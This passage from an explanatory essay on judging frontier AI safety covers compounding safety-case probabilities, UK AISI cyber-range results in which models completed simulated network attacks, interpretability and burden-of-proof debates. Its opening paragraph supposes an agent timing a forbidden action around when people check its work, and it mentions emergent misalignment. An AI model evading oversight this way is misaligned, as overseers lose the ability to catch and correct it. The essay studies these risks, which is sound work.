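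*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists another open objection of high importance, that tools, memory and accumulated context might make an agent stealthier than the model was during testing. For example, an agent with months of notes on when people check its work could time a forbidden action far better than a fresh copy in a test. Fine-tuning can also change a system's behaviour, sometimes on subjects unrelated to the new training data, as the experiments on emergent misalignment found.

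So the claim that use will not add A is credible only for a specified combination of weights, harness, tools and access. An operator who controls all four can keep them as they were in the tests. A developer who sells access to the public controls some of them, and one who publishes the weights controls none.

Goemans and colleagues note a limitation of their own template, which is that it treats each claim as simply true or false. They suggest attaching probabilities instead. The effect can be sobering. If a safety case depends on five independent claims and each is 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is

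0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent.

This is the probability that the argument for safety works, not the probability that the system is safe, since the system might still be safe if one of the claims is false. It is lower than a reader would expect from reading the five claims separately.

### How quickly a verdict expires

UK AISI's cybersecurity tests show how soon new systems can make a correct judgement about old ones out of date. In December 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the best models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level tasks, up from less than 9 per cent in 2023. A model completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025. These were mostly separate exercises, and it would have been reasonable to conclude that no available model could take over a company's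 network by itself.

In April 2026, in three of ten attempts, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network built by UK AISI. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

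It then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two models had. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of successful runs:

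| Results published (2026) | Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

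Another run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which implies with 95 per cent confidence that its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78 per cent. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The testers switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack. Some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI intended. But better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

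In The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, UK AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do in such a simulation, but it does not establish a minimum rate of success against real companies, which may have security staff watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He does think it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

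The security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra by early September, with more reassuring results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This finding and the later one may both be correct, because the targets and conditions differed. But anyone who had generalised from the September result that the model could not defeat strong security would have had to withdraw that claim three months later.

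The verdicts that expire so quickly are mostly about AI in general, or about "current models". The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy still applies to that model, though a better harness might change the result. A company deciding how well to protect itself needs the general verdict, since attackers will use whichever model works best. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. The models released in the spring were well ahead of that trend.

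The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh adds that models with published weights lag four to six months behind the best ones, and expects them to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. At that point, a safety case that relies on the developer's filters and monitoring will no longer cover everyone with access to those abilities.

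### Looking inside the model

Tests sample a system's behaviour, but inspecting its internal processing might reveal the rule that produces that behaviour. When inspection succeeds, as it did with the small network that does clock arithmetic, it supports predictions that no sample of tests could.

Inspection can also help testers interpret a model's failure on a test. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to questions about a dangerous chemical, but a probe can read the right answers from its internal activity. The testers would then know that the model contains the information, and that a different prompt or a little fine-tuning might bring it out. Such evidence is more useful for showing that an ability may be present than for showing that it is absent.

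Showing that a model lacks a particular representation is hard because investigators have to know what to look for and in what form. Someone who had probed Othello-GPT only for "black" and "white" discs, rather than "mine" and "yours", might have concluded that it had no simple representation of the board.

Some neurons, the units that make up a neural network, are also hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Inspection would be much easier if most neurons in a large model each had one clear job, but even an accurate label for every neuron would not show that the model was harmless. A dangerous plan can consist entirely of ordinary concepts, and a label such as "passwords" does not reveal whether the model can use what it represents about passwords to break into a computer network. To find that out, investigators would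 have to trace how the model's parts work together, which they have managed for only some prompts in large models.

Inspecting the weights also leaves out whatever the harness adds, such as stored notes, tools and other agents. For now, inspection is best used alongside tests, so that each may reveal mistakes in the other. Anthropic's risk report similarly uses several lines of argument rather than relying on behavioural tests alone.

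### Who should have to prove what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is difficult to show with high confidence that an AI system cannot perform a dangerous task, partly because test results depend heavily on the examples and prompts that testers choose. People therefore have to decide what they should assume about a system while the evidence is incomplete.

One position is that a system should count as safe until somebody shows how it would cause serious harm. Its supporters can point out that nobody can prove a technology will never do damage, so demanding such proof would have stopped electricity and the internet. Delay also does harm, for example when a useful medical system reaches patients a year late. And asking how the harm would happen separates dangers that engineers can examine and fix from fears too vague for any evidence to count against them.

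Bengio and colleagues take the opposite position about the most advanced AI agents. They invoke the precautionary principle, which they think applies when a possible harm is extremely severe and nobody knows how likely it is. They cite its use in research on dangerous pathogens and on deliberate changes to the climate. They also note that nobody has shown that losing control of AI is impossible. That point is weak by itself, because the same is true of many far-fetched disasters. Their stronger argument is that an irreversible loss of control would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

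Neither position is plausible as a rule without exceptions. Waiting for a demonstrated mechanism works when failures are small, visible and easy to reverse, because users can report them and developers can correct them. It works badly when the first failure might be a catastrophe or the developer cannot recall the system. Requiring proof of harmlessness before any use would exclude nearly every general-purpose model and much ordinary software. Bengio and colleagues ask for less than proof; they want developers to evaluate risks carefully before taking them.

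The disagreement over starting assumptions matters less for cyberattacks than it did, because people who ask for a mechanism now have one. The simulated attacks show what a model could do if someone directed it at a poorly monitored network, though not how much damage it would do in the world. The mechanism for loss of control is more speculative, so the starting assumption still largely determines the conclusion.

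Companies sometimes take on the burden of showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that its preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI asked whether it could rule out the ability, which is more cautious than asking whether it had proved it. But a company that sets its own threshold can also decide how much evidence is enough to rule an ability out.

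Goemans and colleagues add that the acceptable level of risk depends on a system's benefits, and that tests cannot determine that level. A hospital might reasonably decide that a system that saves many lives is worth a small chance of serious error, even though the system is not harmless.

### Systems that do meet the standard

There is good evidence that some learned systems are harmless. The simplest case is a system that people can test on every possible input. The network that adds numbers on a 113-hour clock has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. A computer can run them all in moments, giving a complete record of what the network does without statistics or an understanding of how it works.

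Most useful systems have far too many inputs for that, but it may be possible to limit their outputs. An assessor can then assume that the system always produces the worst output it can, and ask whether serious harm would follow. A chess program would cause no serious harm, because the worst it can do is lose. This argument does not depend on how the program was trained or whether it understands chess, and it would still hold if the program turned out to have a blind spot.

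Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting a system's knowledge, its actions and how far ahead it can plan. These limits reduce risk but may not remove it. For example, a model that predicts toxicity has narrow knowledge, takes no actions and makes no plans, but it can still help a poisoner.

A network that has learned to control the heating in an office building can be judged harmless there without inspecting its neurons or running 3,000 trials, provided its effects are limited enough. Suppose its weights are fixed after installation, it is connected only to the heating, and a separate mechanical device keeps the temperature between 15 and 25 degrees whatever the network does. Its worst possible output would waste some energy and make people put on a jumper. In a ward for premature babies, the same network with the same limits could kill, because 15 degrees is dangerously cold for a newborn.
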